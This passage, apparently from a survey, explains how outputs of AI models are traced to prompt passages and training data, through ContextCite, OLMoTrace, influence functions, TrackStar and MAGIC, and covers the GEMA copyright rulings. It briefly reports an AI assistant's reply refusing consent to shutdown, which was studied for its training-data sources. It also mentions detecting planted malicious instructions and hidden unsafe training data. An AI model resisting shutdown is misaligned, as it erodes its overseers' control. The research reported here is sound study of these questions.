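Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, ignore the model's own citations and measure the effect of each passage. ContextCite is a form of context attribution, and it works much as LIME does on input features:

1. Split the documents in the prompt into sources, usually sentences.
2. Keep a random set of them, each with a probability of one half, and delete the rest.
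3. Compute the probability that the model would give its original answer, word for word, from this reduced prompt. The model doesn't write a new answer. The software multiplies together the probabilities of the original tokens.
4. Repeat with other random sets, then fit a weighted sum that predicts the results from which sources were present. The weights are the attribution scores.

A sum of weights could easily exceed 1, which a probability can't, so ContextCite predicts the logit of the probability p instead. The logit can take any value:

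log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here d is the number of sources, vᵢ is 1 if source i is present and 0 if it isn't, wᵢ is its weight, and b is the prediction for a prompt with no sources.

Suppose a tenant asks how much notice her landlord must give before raising the rent, and the model answers "60 days". The prompt holds three passages. Passage A is a clause in her lease that says 60 days, B is a letter in which the landlord mentions "two months' notice", and C is about parking. With three passages there are only eight combinations, so we can try them all (the probabilities are invented):

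| Passages kept | Probability of "60 days" | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | −2.94 |
| C | 0.06 | −2.75 |
| B | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| B and C | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| A | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| A and C | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| A and B | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| A, B and C | 0.92 | 2.44 |

When the table covers every combination, the best-fitting weight for a passage is the average logit when it is included minus the average when it is left out. For the lease clause that is 1.65 − (−2.12), or about 3.8. The letter gets 1.4 and the parking passage 0.2. ContextCite fits the sum with LASSO, a method that penalizes large weights and sets small ones to exactly zero. A penalty that shrinks each weight by up to 0.3 leaves 3.5 for the clause, 1.1 for the letter and 0 for the parking passage.

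If 60 days were also the usual legal period where she lives, the model might have given that answer from memory and cited the lease afterward. The probability would then stay near 0.92 in every row, including the one with no passages, and all three weights would be close to zero.

One of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples had 98 sentences, too many to try every combination, so they used 32 random sets. Ordinary curve fitting can't find 98 weights from 32 measurements, but LASSO can come close if most of the true weights are near zero. In their data, a statement usually did depend on only a handful of sentences.

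ContextCite tested its sentence scores on two small open models, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. The test deleted the top-ranked sentences and measured how far the answer's probability fell. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, including removing one sentence at a time and ranking sentences by their similarity to the answer. Ranking by attention weights, the numbers inside a model that control how much each token draws on the others, came close to ContextCite on one model and did poorly on the other.

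ContextCite also makes the support check more useful by identifying which passages to read. If the sentences that an answer depended on don't support it, the model may have misread them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a model was much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones when it was given only the top-scoring sentences instead of the whole prompt. When they hid malicious instructions in documents, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

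When two passages repeat the same fact, the scores, like Shapley values, don't show whether either one would have been enough on its own. The method also requires the full prompt and the model's token probabilities, so a member of the public who sees only an answer and some links can't run it.

Long answers pose a subtler problem. ContextCite keeps the earlier sentences of an answer fixed when it scores a later one. If the model first writes "The lease says 60 days" and later advises the tenant to expect 60 days' notice, the lease can score near zero for that advice, because the earlier sentence already contains the number. This problem could be much worse if a model writes pages of reasoning before it answers. The analyst would have to trace the answer to the reasoning and then the reasoning to the documents.

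Reducing computation is another reason for newer methods, since 32 extra runs for every answer is a lot for a busy search engine. *DeltaTrace* (2026) aims at efficient attribution for reasoning models and uses signed scores to separate what raised an outcome from what lowered it. It also connects attribution to training, where the credit for a step is the expected reward after taking it minus the expected reward after a step the model might have taken instead. This compares the step with a typical alternative rather than with its absence, which makes sense for an argument, where deleting a step may leave nonsense.

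### Guaranteeing credit to the sources that mattered

Readers want citations so they can check an answer, and the people who wrote the sources want them for credit. In *Attribution in the Age of AI*, published by the open-licensing nonprofit Creative Commons, Hardinges and Bejan (2026) argue that missing credit isn't an inevitable result of how AI works. A system that retrieves documents can identify and link to them. Yet Hardinges and Bejan cite a study in which more than 30% of answers from leading search-enabled models gave no sources.

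Two designs make it easier for a reader to trace a claim to its source. A feature of Anthropic's Claude cuts documents into numbered chunks and copies the cited chunks into the answer verbatim. The small open models from Pleias write the answer and the supporting quotation together, which is more flexible but can't guarantee that the quotation is exact. Neither design helps an author whose page shaped the answer but wasn't cited.

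Counterfactual credit attribution is a mathematical condition that would protect that author. Livni, Moran and colleagues (2024), in *Credit Attribution and Stable Compression*, proposed it for algorithms that learn from data. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models*, apply it to language models that consult a set of documents as they answer. The system must output a list of credited documents along with its text. For each document s, it must either credit s every time or satisfy

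(outputs with s available, when the system doesn't credit s) ≈ (outputs with s removed)

Both sides are probability distributions, P and Q. The sign ≈ means that P(E) ≤ e^ε Q(E) + δ for every set E of possible outputs, and that the same holds with P and Q exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero, the distributions must be identical, so an uncredited document cannot influence the output. Larger values allow some influence.

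A system that always credits every document passes this check automatically, but its credit lists are useless, so the lists also need to be short. A system that never credits anything passes only if no single document noticeably affects its output, which is the condition set by differential privacy, a well-known standard for protecting personal records.

#### Each word can pass while the whole text fails

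Cohen and Zhang prove that a system can violate counterfactual credit attribution even if each next-word choice satisfies it and the system credits every document credited at any step. Their proof uses a model that writes two letters and has one document. Differential privacy does allow systems to be built step by step in this way, with some loss at each step.

The first letter is "a" with probability 0.01 and "b" otherwise, whether or not the model has the document. (The proof allows any small number in place of 0.01.) If the first letter is "b", the second is always "a", and the model credits the document if it was available. If the first letter is "a" and the model doesn't have the document, the second is always "b". If it does have the document, the second letter is equally likely to be "a", with the document credited, or "b", without credit.

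Each step meets the condition with ε and δ at zero, but the whole text does not. If the text starts with "a", the uncredited next choice is always "b", as it would be without the document. If it starts with "b", the system always credits the document, which the condition permits. The only uncredited output is therefore "ab", so it has a probability of 1 among uncredited outputs. With the document removed, "ab" has a probability of 0.01. As that probability is made smaller, the ratio between the two grows without limit.

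Much of the problem comes from crediting the document after "b", where it changed nothing. Without that credit, "ab" would make up about 0.5% of the uncredited outputs, compared with 1% without the document. That still fails the strict condition, but by a factor of two instead of a hundred. Generous crediting can therefore break the guarantee, even though it seems safe.

#### Adding credit to an existing model

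The second result concerns software that a company would wrap around its existing model to add credit to the outputs. The software can query the model for a next token or the probability of one, but can't inspect the model's internals. Cohen and Zhang prove that in the worst case the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the length of the output.

Their proof uses a model that writes 50 coin flips and then one more (50 stands in for any length). The document has an effect only if the first 50 flips match a secret sequence, in which case it biases the last one. Finding the secret sequence by querying the model means searching through 2⁵⁰ possibilities, about a quadrillion. But a system that credited the document as rarely as the condition allows would reveal the sequence. It would credit the document at a fixed rate whenever the prompt was the beginning of the sequence, and never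 otherwise, so anyone could work out the sequence one flip at a time. Adding credit must therefore take many queries too, because otherwise it would provide a quick way to find the sequence.

The same example made Cohen and Zhang doubt the definition, because the system has to credit the document often although it affects fewer than one answer in a quadrillion. Suppose ε and δ are zero and the document makes one particular sequence of 51 flips 40% rarer. The uncredited outputs must contain that sequence as often as they would without the document. The system can restore the sequence's share only by removing other outputs from the uncredited pool, so it has to credit the document in 40% of its answers, even though no one could ever detect the document's influence.

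The impossibility result therefore rests on demanding assumptions. It sets δ to zero, so even a vanishingly rare exception counts. It requires the wrapped model to write the same text with exactly the same probabilities, and it compares the crediting with the minimum that the condition allows. Cohen and Zhang leave open whether a positive δ would help. They conjecture that allowing small changes to the text would not help if those changes have to shrink fast enough as outputs get longer. Access to the model's internals might also help, and it makes the problem easy for their own coin-flip models. Some simple extra condition on each next-word choice might also make the whole text pass.

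Neither proof rules out checking a single answer by removing one document and running the model again. The difficulty is guaranteeing correct credit for every answer the system might give. Even a system with that guarantee would credit only the documents it consults while answering, so an author whose page the model learned from in training would still get no credit.

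## Searching the training data for the text behind an output

When a model answers from memory, the text it learned from is in its training data, so an obvious step is to search that data for text that matches the answer. For most commercial models only the developer can do this, because the data are secret. The Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit, publishes the training data of its OLMo language models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an OLMo answer with all of this data while the user waits.

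For the model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, OLMoTrace searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, from every stage of training. At its launch in 2025, OLMoTrace covered three OLMo models. The same method would work for any other model if whoever runs the search has the full training data.

### How OLMoTrace finds matches

OLMoTrace works in five steps:

1. Find every span (a stretch of the answer) that appears word for word in the training data. A span can't continue past the end of a sentence or cut a word in half, and it counts only if no longer matching span contains it.
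2. Keep the rarest spans, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Fetch the documents that contain each span. If there are more than ten, pick ten at random.
4. Merge overlapping spans, and merge passages that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard search-engine formula that rewards shared words, especially uncommon ones. The formula compares each document with the user's prompt and the whole answer.

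The first step is the hard one, since reading through 4.6 trillion tokens for every answer would take far too long. OLMoTrace avoids this with an index of suffixes. A suffix is everything from some position in a text to its end, so "the dog saw the cat" has five, which in alphabetical order are:

- cat
- dog saw the cat
- saw the cat
- the cat
- the dog saw the cat

Suppose a model trained on this sentence writes "the dog ran". In the list, those words would fall between "the cat" and "the dog saw the cat". Alphabetical order puts phrases with the same beginning next to each other, so the longest match must be with one of those two neighbors. A single lookup therefore finds the longest match, "the dog", without trying "the", "the dog" and "the dog ran" separately. The software then repeats the lookup from the next word. "Dog ran" matches only "dog", which the software discards because "the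 dog" already contains it.

A lookup works like finding a name in a phone book by opening it in the middle, discarding the wrong half, and repeating. A list of trillions of entries takes only about 40 steps. OLMoTrace divides its index into 12 parts and reads the disk twice per step in each part, so each token of the answer takes 40 × 2 × 12 = 960 reads. The disks can handle 80,000 reads a second, enough to process a 100-token answer in 1.2 seconds. In a test on 98 real conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the first three stages of OLMoTrace took 4.46 seconds on average.

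Most of the spans this finds are useless, because stock phrases appear everywhere. The second step removes them by computing each span's unigram probability, which is the product of its tokens' frequencies in the training data:

P(span) = p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(t_k)

Take "the capital of Germany is Berlin", and treat each word as one token. If the frequencies are 0.05 for "the", 0.0001 for "capital", 0.02 for "of", 0.01 for "is", and 0.00001 each for "Germany" and "Berlin" (all invented), then

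0.05 × 0.0001 × 0.02 × 0.00001 × 0.01 × 0.00001 = 10⁻¹⁹

The phrase "and it is one of the most" is one word longer, but its probability, again using invented frequencies, is 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is 40,000 times higher. OLMoTrace would therefore keep the sentence about Berlin first. Liu, Blanton and colleagues originally kept the longest spans, but switching to the rarest ones raised the share of top-ranked documents that were relevant from 57% to 64%.

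### What a match leaves open

"Relevant" here means on the right topic, scored from 0 to 3. For a question about breast cancer symptoms, a passage about heart attack symptoms scores 0, one about cancer in general scores 1, one about a side effect of breast cancer treatment scores 2, and one about a symptom specific to breast cancer scores 3. In the final version of OLMoTrace, the first document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50, so a typical result is roughly on topic but not quite what the user asked about.

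Those scores came from the language model GPT-4o. A human expert had rated an earlier version, and GPT-4o's ratings mostly agreed with the expert's (a correlation of 0.73), though they were slightly lower. But Liu, Blanton and colleagues also used GPT-4o's ratings to choose the final settings, which may inflate the result a little.

Even a document that scores 3 may not support the answer. A page about whether a rash is a symptom of breast cancer is exactly on topic even if it contradicts the answer. The user can at least open the document, which often comes with a link to the original web page, and judge whether it supports the claim.

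It is harder to judge whether the answer depended on the document. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that a match shouldn't be read as a cause of the output, a citation for it or evidence supporting it. Their own examples are in tension with this warning. In one, OLMo correctly solves a problem from a mathematics competition, and OLMoTrace finds one of its steps, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, word for word in the training data. They say this helps explain how the model learned mathematics. But a model that had learned the formula from other problems could have written the same line.

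The limit of ten documents makes this worse for well-known facts. If thousands of pages contain the words "the capital of Germany is Berlin", the user sees ten chosen at random, and a model trained without those ten would almost certainly give the same answer. The search also matches only the exact words of the answer, so if the model learned the fact from a page that says "Berlin, Germany's capital", the search will miss that page.

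Influence functions use gradients to estimate directly how much each training example affected an output. Liu, Blanton and colleagues think they require too much computation for trillions of tokens, so they search for training text that matches the output instead, assuming that it probably influenced the output. This is a reasonable way to find candidates, but OLMoTrace doesn't test the assumption.

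### Searching among decoys

A document can also share nearly all its wording with the right source but lack the one fact that matters. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) built a benchmark called FakeWiki to test how well search methods handle such documents. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about people, places and events that don't exist, then further trained nine open-weight models of roughly one to eight billion parameters on the articles. Since the subjects are invented, the models can't have learned about them anywhere else.

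FakeWiki also includes paraphrases of each article, which keep the facts, and decoys, which keep the name, the topic and much of the wording but delete or alter the facts needed to answer questions about the article. As an invented example, suppose an article says that the lighthouse on Lake Orvane opened in 1871, and someone asks the model for the year. The answer "1871" gives a search almost nothing to match. Adding the question to the search helps, but "lighthouse" and "Lake Orvane" match the decoy as well as the original article.

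Li and colleagues asked each question in five ways: plainly, with many words swapped for unrelated ones, inside a role-play, surrounded by filler text, and indirectly. For each answer, a search method had to rank the documents. The measure was

Recall@10 = answers with a valid source among the top ten documents / all answers

The best of eleven ordinary text-search methods averaged 37.3% across the nine models and five kinds of question. These methods compared either the words in the texts or their embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

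A second method, SteerFuse, adds evidence from the model's activations, the intermediate values that it computes as it runs. The software has the model read each candidate document D and averages its activations at one layer into a list of numbers v_D. It represents the answer r by another list, g_r, which adds up the numbers that the model's final layer associates with each token of the answer. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

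score(r, D) = cos(g_r, v_D)

A high score suggests that nudging the model's internal state toward the document would make the answer more likely. Combining this score with text similarity raised the average to 42.3%. The score still doesn't measure what the model learned in training, because v_D comes from having the model read the document now, so a document it never trained on could score just as well.

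The most successful method, at 52.2%, was a small network that Li and colleagues trained to match answers with their sources, using decoys and other similar documents as examples of wrong matches. It beat the best text search in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and question type. They tested it on articles kept out of its own training, so it hadn't simply memorized the pairs. But training it required many answers with known sources, which an auditor of a commercial model rarely has.

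Suppose an auditor checks 100 answers and reads the top ten documents for each. She would find a valid source for about 37 answers with the best text search and about 52 with the trained network. With the network, she would still read 480 documents for the other 48 answers without finding a valid source. She couldn't conclude that the source was missing from the training data, because in FakeWiki the training data always contains it.

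Her real task would be easier in one way and harder in another. Plain questions are easier than the disguised ones, which lower the average. But OLMo's training data contain about 900,000 times as many documents as FakeWiki has original articles, including far more near misses.

*DataDignity* describes its task as training data attribution, but its score measures support, counting a document as correct if it contains the facts behind the question. Li and colleagues didn't retrain the models without particular documents to see which answers changed. The models also appear to have trained on the decoys. If a decoy gives the year as 1874 and the model repeats that, the answer probably came from the decoy, yet the benchmark counts the decoy as a wrong match.

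### Resemblance in music

A generated song may have no words to look up, so music search software compares embeddings of the sound. *Exploring Musical Roots* (Barnett, Flores Garcia and Pardo, 2024) presents such a method for finding existing recordings that resemble a generated one, partly to help users avoid copying an artist by accident. A user about to release a song needs to know if it sounds like someone else's, whatever caused the resemblance.

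*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026), a paper on music attribution, reviews such methods and cites work in which the software's similarity rankings largely agreed with human listeners. This agreement is good evidence that the software measures resemblance, but it doesn't show whether an output depended on a particular training song. Two songs with the same chords and drum pattern will sound alike even if the model trained on neither of them, or trained on hundreds of similar songs.

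The distinction affects who gets paid. In *Computational Copyright*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) propose dividing royalties among the owners of the training music according to its effect on each generated piece. They found that perceived similarity identifies the most influential recordings but misses the broader contribution of the rest. Royalties based on resemblance would therefore reward the closest sound-alikes and pay little or nothing for the many recordings that taught the model basic elements such as bass lines.

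### What reproduced text can prove

A long, nearly exact match is much stronger evidence, but it can show only that a text, or a copy of it, was in the training data.

A match is stronger evidence that a model saw a text in training when the model is unlikely to have produced the same words by chance, which is also why OLMoTrace prefers rare spans. If a model has never seen a certain song but guesses each next word correctly one time in five, its probability of producing 50 words of the lyrics in a row is 0.2⁵⁰, or about 10⁻³⁵, so a match of that length practically rules out chance. If it guesses each word of a five-word cliché with probability 0.8, it will produce the whole phrase about one time in three (0.8⁵), so that match doesn't show that the model saw a particular text.

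The Munich Regional Court relied on similar reasoning in November 2025, when it ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German rights society for songwriters and music publishers. The case concerned nine well-known German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, the court found that ChatGPT could reproduce large parts of the lyrics almost word for word in response to simple requests, such as asking for the lyrics to a named song. Some answers contained invented lines, mostly at the beginning or end, but the songs were still recognizable. The court held that the text was too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

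However, both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, so the match didn't have to prove that. They disagreed about whether the model contained copies. OpenAI argued that its models store statistical patterns from the whole dataset, not particular texts, and that GEMA should have to identify where in the model the lyrics were. The court rejected this. Intellepedia's *When Chatbots Sing Songs AI Outputs and Copyright Liability* explains that, in the court's view, comparing the lyrics with the output was enough to establish that the model had memorized them.

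If a model reliably returns song lyrics with web search off, in response to a short request that contains none of them, it seems the information must be stored somewhere, however the parameters encode it. Whether that stored information is a "copy" in the legal sense is a separate question that no technical test can settle.

The Munich Regional Court held that both the lyrics memorized in the model and the lyrics in its answers are reproductions under copyright law (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). Germany's exception for text and data mining covers copies made while preparing the training data but not the training of the model itself. The court largely granted GEMA's claims for an injunction, disclosure and damages, but dismissed a further claim that ChatGPT had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the wrong source (PwC Deutschland,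 2025, *LG München*).

OpenAI has appealed the judgment, and according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026), the company says the court misunderstood how the models work. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a page that tracks the case, lists it as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

The same court extended its reasoning to music on July 31, 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, whose software generates songs from written prompts. Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno* reports that the disputed outputs were very similar to hits such as "Mambo No. 5" and "Daddy Cool". This time the court itself found that the company had trained on works from GEMA's repertoire, and it held that a stored work is a copy if a simple open-ended prompt can retrieve it. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) adds that the court compared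 the model to an MP3 file, which discards some of a recording's detail but still contains the song. Suno has said it will appeal. The High Court of England and Wales took a different view of what counts as a copy in a 2025 case about an image generator.

The MP3 comparison fits works that a model reproduces on request, but not those that nobody can extract, which are probably the great majority. Even when a model reproduces a song, the output doesn't show which of the many copies online the model learned from. Most outputs may have no particular source to find, even with full access. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) describes MIT research that found no particular source for most images from generators trained on large datasets.

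### When the training data are closed

Most companies that build music generators don't disclose what they trained on, according to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026). Musicians therefore usually can't search the training data for their own work. A novelist who suspects that a commercial language model learned from her book is in much the same position.

She can do what GEMA did and ask the model for her text. If it returns several paragraphs nearly word for word, with web search off and none of the text in her prompt, she has strong evidence that it trained on her book. She learns very little if it doesn't, because the company may have filtered such answers out, or the model may have trained on the book without memorizing it. GEMA's songs were famous, so they probably appeared many times in the training data, which makes memorization more likely.

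She can also search public datasets. The Atlantic runs a free search tool for several of them, and CDM's *Music in training sets is the new Spotify Wrapped* (2026) describes musicians finding their own songs there. A hit shows that a work is in a dataset that AI developers widely use, but not that a particular company used it or that the work affected any particular output.

Some researchers are developing tests for whether a given work was in a model's training data, using only the model's outputs. Even a very accurate test can mislead on a large catalog. Suppose a test correctly flags 99% of the songs that a company trained on and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If the company used 100 songs out of a catalog of 10,000, the test will flag 99 of those and 198 others, so two-thirds of the flags will be false. If the company used half the catalog, only about 2% of the flags will be false. Whoever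 runs the test usually doesn't know how much of the catalog the company used.

The remaining option is to make the company show its records. The Munich court ordered disclosure in both of GEMA's cases, though both judgments are open to appeal. So reproduced text may persuade a court to order the company to reveal more than the output itself shows. The novelist has no such evidence if the model never repeats her sentences, even if it learned a good deal from them.

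## Estimating which training examples changed an output

A text search can find training documents that resemble an output, but showing that the output depended on one of them takes a removal test. For training data this is called leave-one-out retraining, and it defines what training data attribution tries to measure:

effect of removing z = f(model trained without z) − f(model trained on everything)

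Here z is a training example and f is a number that describes the output, usually the model's loss on that output. If the loss rises when z is removed from the training data, z helped the model produce the output.

Each retraining tests only one example. Even at one training run a day, testing all 3.2 billion of OLMo's training documents would take almost nine million years. Attribution methods estimate the effect of retraining without doing it, so the main test of a method is how well its estimates match the results of real retraining.

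### The influence function

Influence functions estimate how a model would change if one training example were removed, without retraining the model. They use calculus to find the effect of a very small change in the example's weight, then extrapolate to removing it entirely. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought this old statistical tool to neural networks.

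At the parameters θ̂ that minimize the average loss, the average gradient is zero. Now give example z a small extra weight ε. This adds ε∇L(z, θ̂) to the gradient, so the parameters have to move by some amount Δ to bring the total back to zero. Moving them by Δ changes the average gradient by about HΔ, where H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how fast the gradient changes as each parameter moves. Therefore

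HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, which gives Δ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. To get the effect on a particular output, multiply the shift in the parameters by the gradient of the loss on that output:

change in loss ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_output, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

A training example scores highly if its gradient aligns with the output's gradient, especially in directions where the rest of the data only weakly constrain the parameters.

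We can check the approximation by hand on a model with a single parameter, θ. The model trains on the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 with the squared error (z − θ)² as its loss, so it learns to predict their mean, 5. Without the 8 it would predict 4, a change of −1. The gradient for the 8 is −2 × (8 − 5) = −6 and the Hessian is 2, so the formula for the shift gives an estimated change of (1/4) × (−6) / 2 = −0.75.

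The estimate understates the change because it assumes the prediction changes linearly with the weight. With extra weight ε on the 8, the exact prediction is (5 + 8ε)/(1 + ε). Its slope is 3 at ε = 0, but the curve gets steeper as ε falls to −1/4. With n numbers, the estimate is (n − 1)/n of the true change, so with a million numbers the error would hardly matter. But the error still matters when a large share of the data is removed. Without both the 6 and the 8, the mean is 3, a change of −2, but the two estimates add up to only −1.

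Koh and Liang checked their estimates against actual retraining, using images of handwritten digits. For logistic regression, a simple classifier, the predicted and actual changes matched closely for the 500 training images with the largest scores. For a small neural network, they continued training from the finished parameters instead of starting over, which is an easier test because the new model stays close to the old one.

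Their experiments also show that a training example can resemble an input and still make the model less likely to classify it correctly. When a classifier learned to tell 1s from 7s, many training images of a 7 made it less confident that another 7 was a 7. A search for similar labeled images would have listed some of these as sources of the right answer.

### Datamodels, TRAK and how to score them

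For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian has 10¹⁸ entries, which makes it too large to store or invert. Datamodels avoid the Hessian by applying ContextCite's procedure to training data. They train a new model on each random subset, whereas ContextCite reruns one model on parts of a prompt.

The scores come from real retraining, so they need no assumptions about the shape of the loss, but they take an enormous amount of computation. According to *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025), the original work trained three million small networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs. A later project with a less demanding goal still needed more than 10,000 networks.

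TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, again uses gradients. It computes one for the output and one for every training example, then compresses each into a much shorter list of numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves how closely two gradients align. Each training example's score is the dot product of its compressed gradient with the output's, corrected using the correlations among the compressed training gradients in place of the Hessian. If there is enough compute, TRAK averages the scores over several trained models.

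Researchers usually compare such methods by their linear datamodeling score, which Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute like this:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, each missing, say, 1% of the examples.
2. Retrain the model on each subset and measure its loss on the output.
3. Predict the same losses by adding up the attribution scores of the missing examples.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and the actual losses.

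A score of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and guessing would score 0 on average. If a method predicts the order A, B, C, D for four subsets and retraining gives A, C, B, D, the method scores 0.8.

This test checks attribution scores against actual retraining, but it is incomplete. It measures only order, which doubling every attribution score leaves unchanged, so a method can do perfectly while being wrong about the size of every effect. The test also uses random groups of examples, whereas people mostly read the top ten, so a method could be good at adding up thousands of small effects and still rank the wrong document first.

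### Stating a fact and influencing its prediction

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) was the first attempt to apply influence functions to very large language models, with up to 52 billion parameters. It used EK-FAC, an approximation that breaks the Hessian into blocks small enough to invert.

One test case in "Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" was an AI assistant's reply that it did not consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages merely shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". In the largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. Influence was generally spread over many passages, which suggests that typical outputs don't come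 from memorizing a handful of texts. Influence also fell almost to zero when key phrases appeared in the opposite order from the output. For example, a page that mentions Berlin before Germany might have had little effect on an answer that mentions Germany first.

These results are suggestive, but Grosse and colleagues did not validate them by retraining. They checked their approximation against a different quantity describing a small adjustment to the finished model, and they acknowledge that influence functions for neural networks poorly predict the effect of actually removing an example from the training data. They also searched only a fraction of that data, so the Hal scene is only known to be the most influential of the passages they examined.

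In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million passages (160 billion tokens) and ranked all of the passages for each of 5,415 facts. Their gradient method, TrackStar, resembles TRAK with extra corrections, including one that stops long passages from scoring highly just because their gradients are large.

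The researchers tested the top ten passages for each fact in two ways. They measured support by checking whether each passage stated the fact. They measured influence by giving the finished model one more training step on that passage and recording how much the probability of the right answer rose.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in probability after one more step |
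|---|---|---|
| BM25 keyword search | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but much worse at finding passages that change the model's output. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, even those known to state the fact changed the output less than TrackStar's picks did (0.52 points against 0.90).

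Some of those picks make sense. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and TrackStar's top passage was about a political scientist in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. Chang and colleagues think the model may have been guessing from the name. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam. Other picks are noise, such as the podcast page that ranked first for a question about the city where Cadillac was founded.

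The one-step test favors TrackStar, though, because a gradient score roughly predicts what one more training step on a passage would do to the finished model, which is nearly what the test measures. The test doesn't remove passages from the training data, so it can't show which ones the answer would have failed without. A page that taught the model a fact early in training may have little left to teach it by the end, and would score low on both measures. Chang and colleagues suspect this happened with very common facts. The experiment does show that the passages that support an answer can differ from those that most influence the finished model, but this difference shrank as models got larger and trained for longer.

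Their results also show that small tests can overstate how well a method works at scale. When TRAK ranked about 300 candidate sentences, it scored 0.401 on a measure where 1 means that a correct sentence always comes first. With 19.6 million candidates, it scored 0.001.

### How close the newest methods come

MAGIC's estimates come closest to the results of retraining. Software can differentiate each training step, so MAGIC trains the model once and then works backward from the last step to the first, computing how each example's weight at each step affected the final output. Adding up these effects for an example gives the exact slope of the output with respect to that example's weight, without using an approximate Hessian.

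Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random 1% subsets of the training data. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, its predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual results, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model that they fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. Unlike the earlier methods, MAGIC also got the sizes of the effects about right. Its accuracy declined when they removed as much as 20% of the data, because even with an exact slope, its estimates follow a straight line. This is also why the estimate for the 6 and the 8 together was worse than for the 8 alone.

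However, each output needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computation as the original training. This took 15 minutes on one processor for CIFAR-10, but it would be impractical for a large language model with many outputs to explain. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) proposes a method for recovering the slopes for many outputs at once.

For image generators, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, reverse the question. Making a model forget each training image in turn, to see which loss spoils a generated picture, would take far too long. Their method, MUCS, makes the model forget the *generated* picture and looks for the training images that it then handles worse. It continues training a copy of the model on the original data while pushing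 up the loss on the generated picture, and stops when that loss is close to what an untrained model would have. Each training image then gets the score

(L₂ − L₁) / (L₂ + L₁)

where L₁ is the original model's loss on the image and L₂ is the altered copy's. A rise from 0.10 to 0.20 scores 0.33, but a rise from 0.50 to 0.60 scores only 0.09, because the image was already hard for the model. These models work by removing random noise, so MUCS averages the score over 100 samples of noise and uses the same samples for every image. Using different noise each time made the results much worse.

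Serrà and colleagues acknowledge that forgetting the picture doesn't prove that the training images caused it, so they retrained. They removed the top 2% of training images for each of 20 generated pictures (up to 40% of the data in all), trained a new model from scratch, and generated the pictures again from the same random starting points. Then they measured whether the pictures changed more than after removing images at random. On a scale where 0.5 means no difference from random removal and 1 means perfect separation, MUCS averaged 0.90 on CIFAR-10, 0.84 on a set of artworks and 0.76 on captioned photographs, while the best competitors scored 0.79, 0.76 and 0.72.

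Unlike the linear datamodeling score, this test focuses on the top of the list. But 2% of CIFAR-10 is 1,000 images, so success shows only that they mattered as a group, not whether the first image on the list mattered more than the thousandth. The test also used images no larger than 64 by 64 pixels.

Checks like these can take hundreds of training runs, so *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for language models, mostly tests whether attribution scores are useful. No method was best on every task, and simple alternatives often did as well or better. One task was to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples hidden among 10,000 harmless ones. On an 8-billion-parameter model, comparing the model's internal representations of the texts scored 0.99 out of 1, while the best gradient method scored 0.63. When the harmless data included refusals of toxic requests, which resemble the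 unsafe examples, those scores fell to 0.59 and 0.44, while a ready-made safety classifier stayed at about 0.82.

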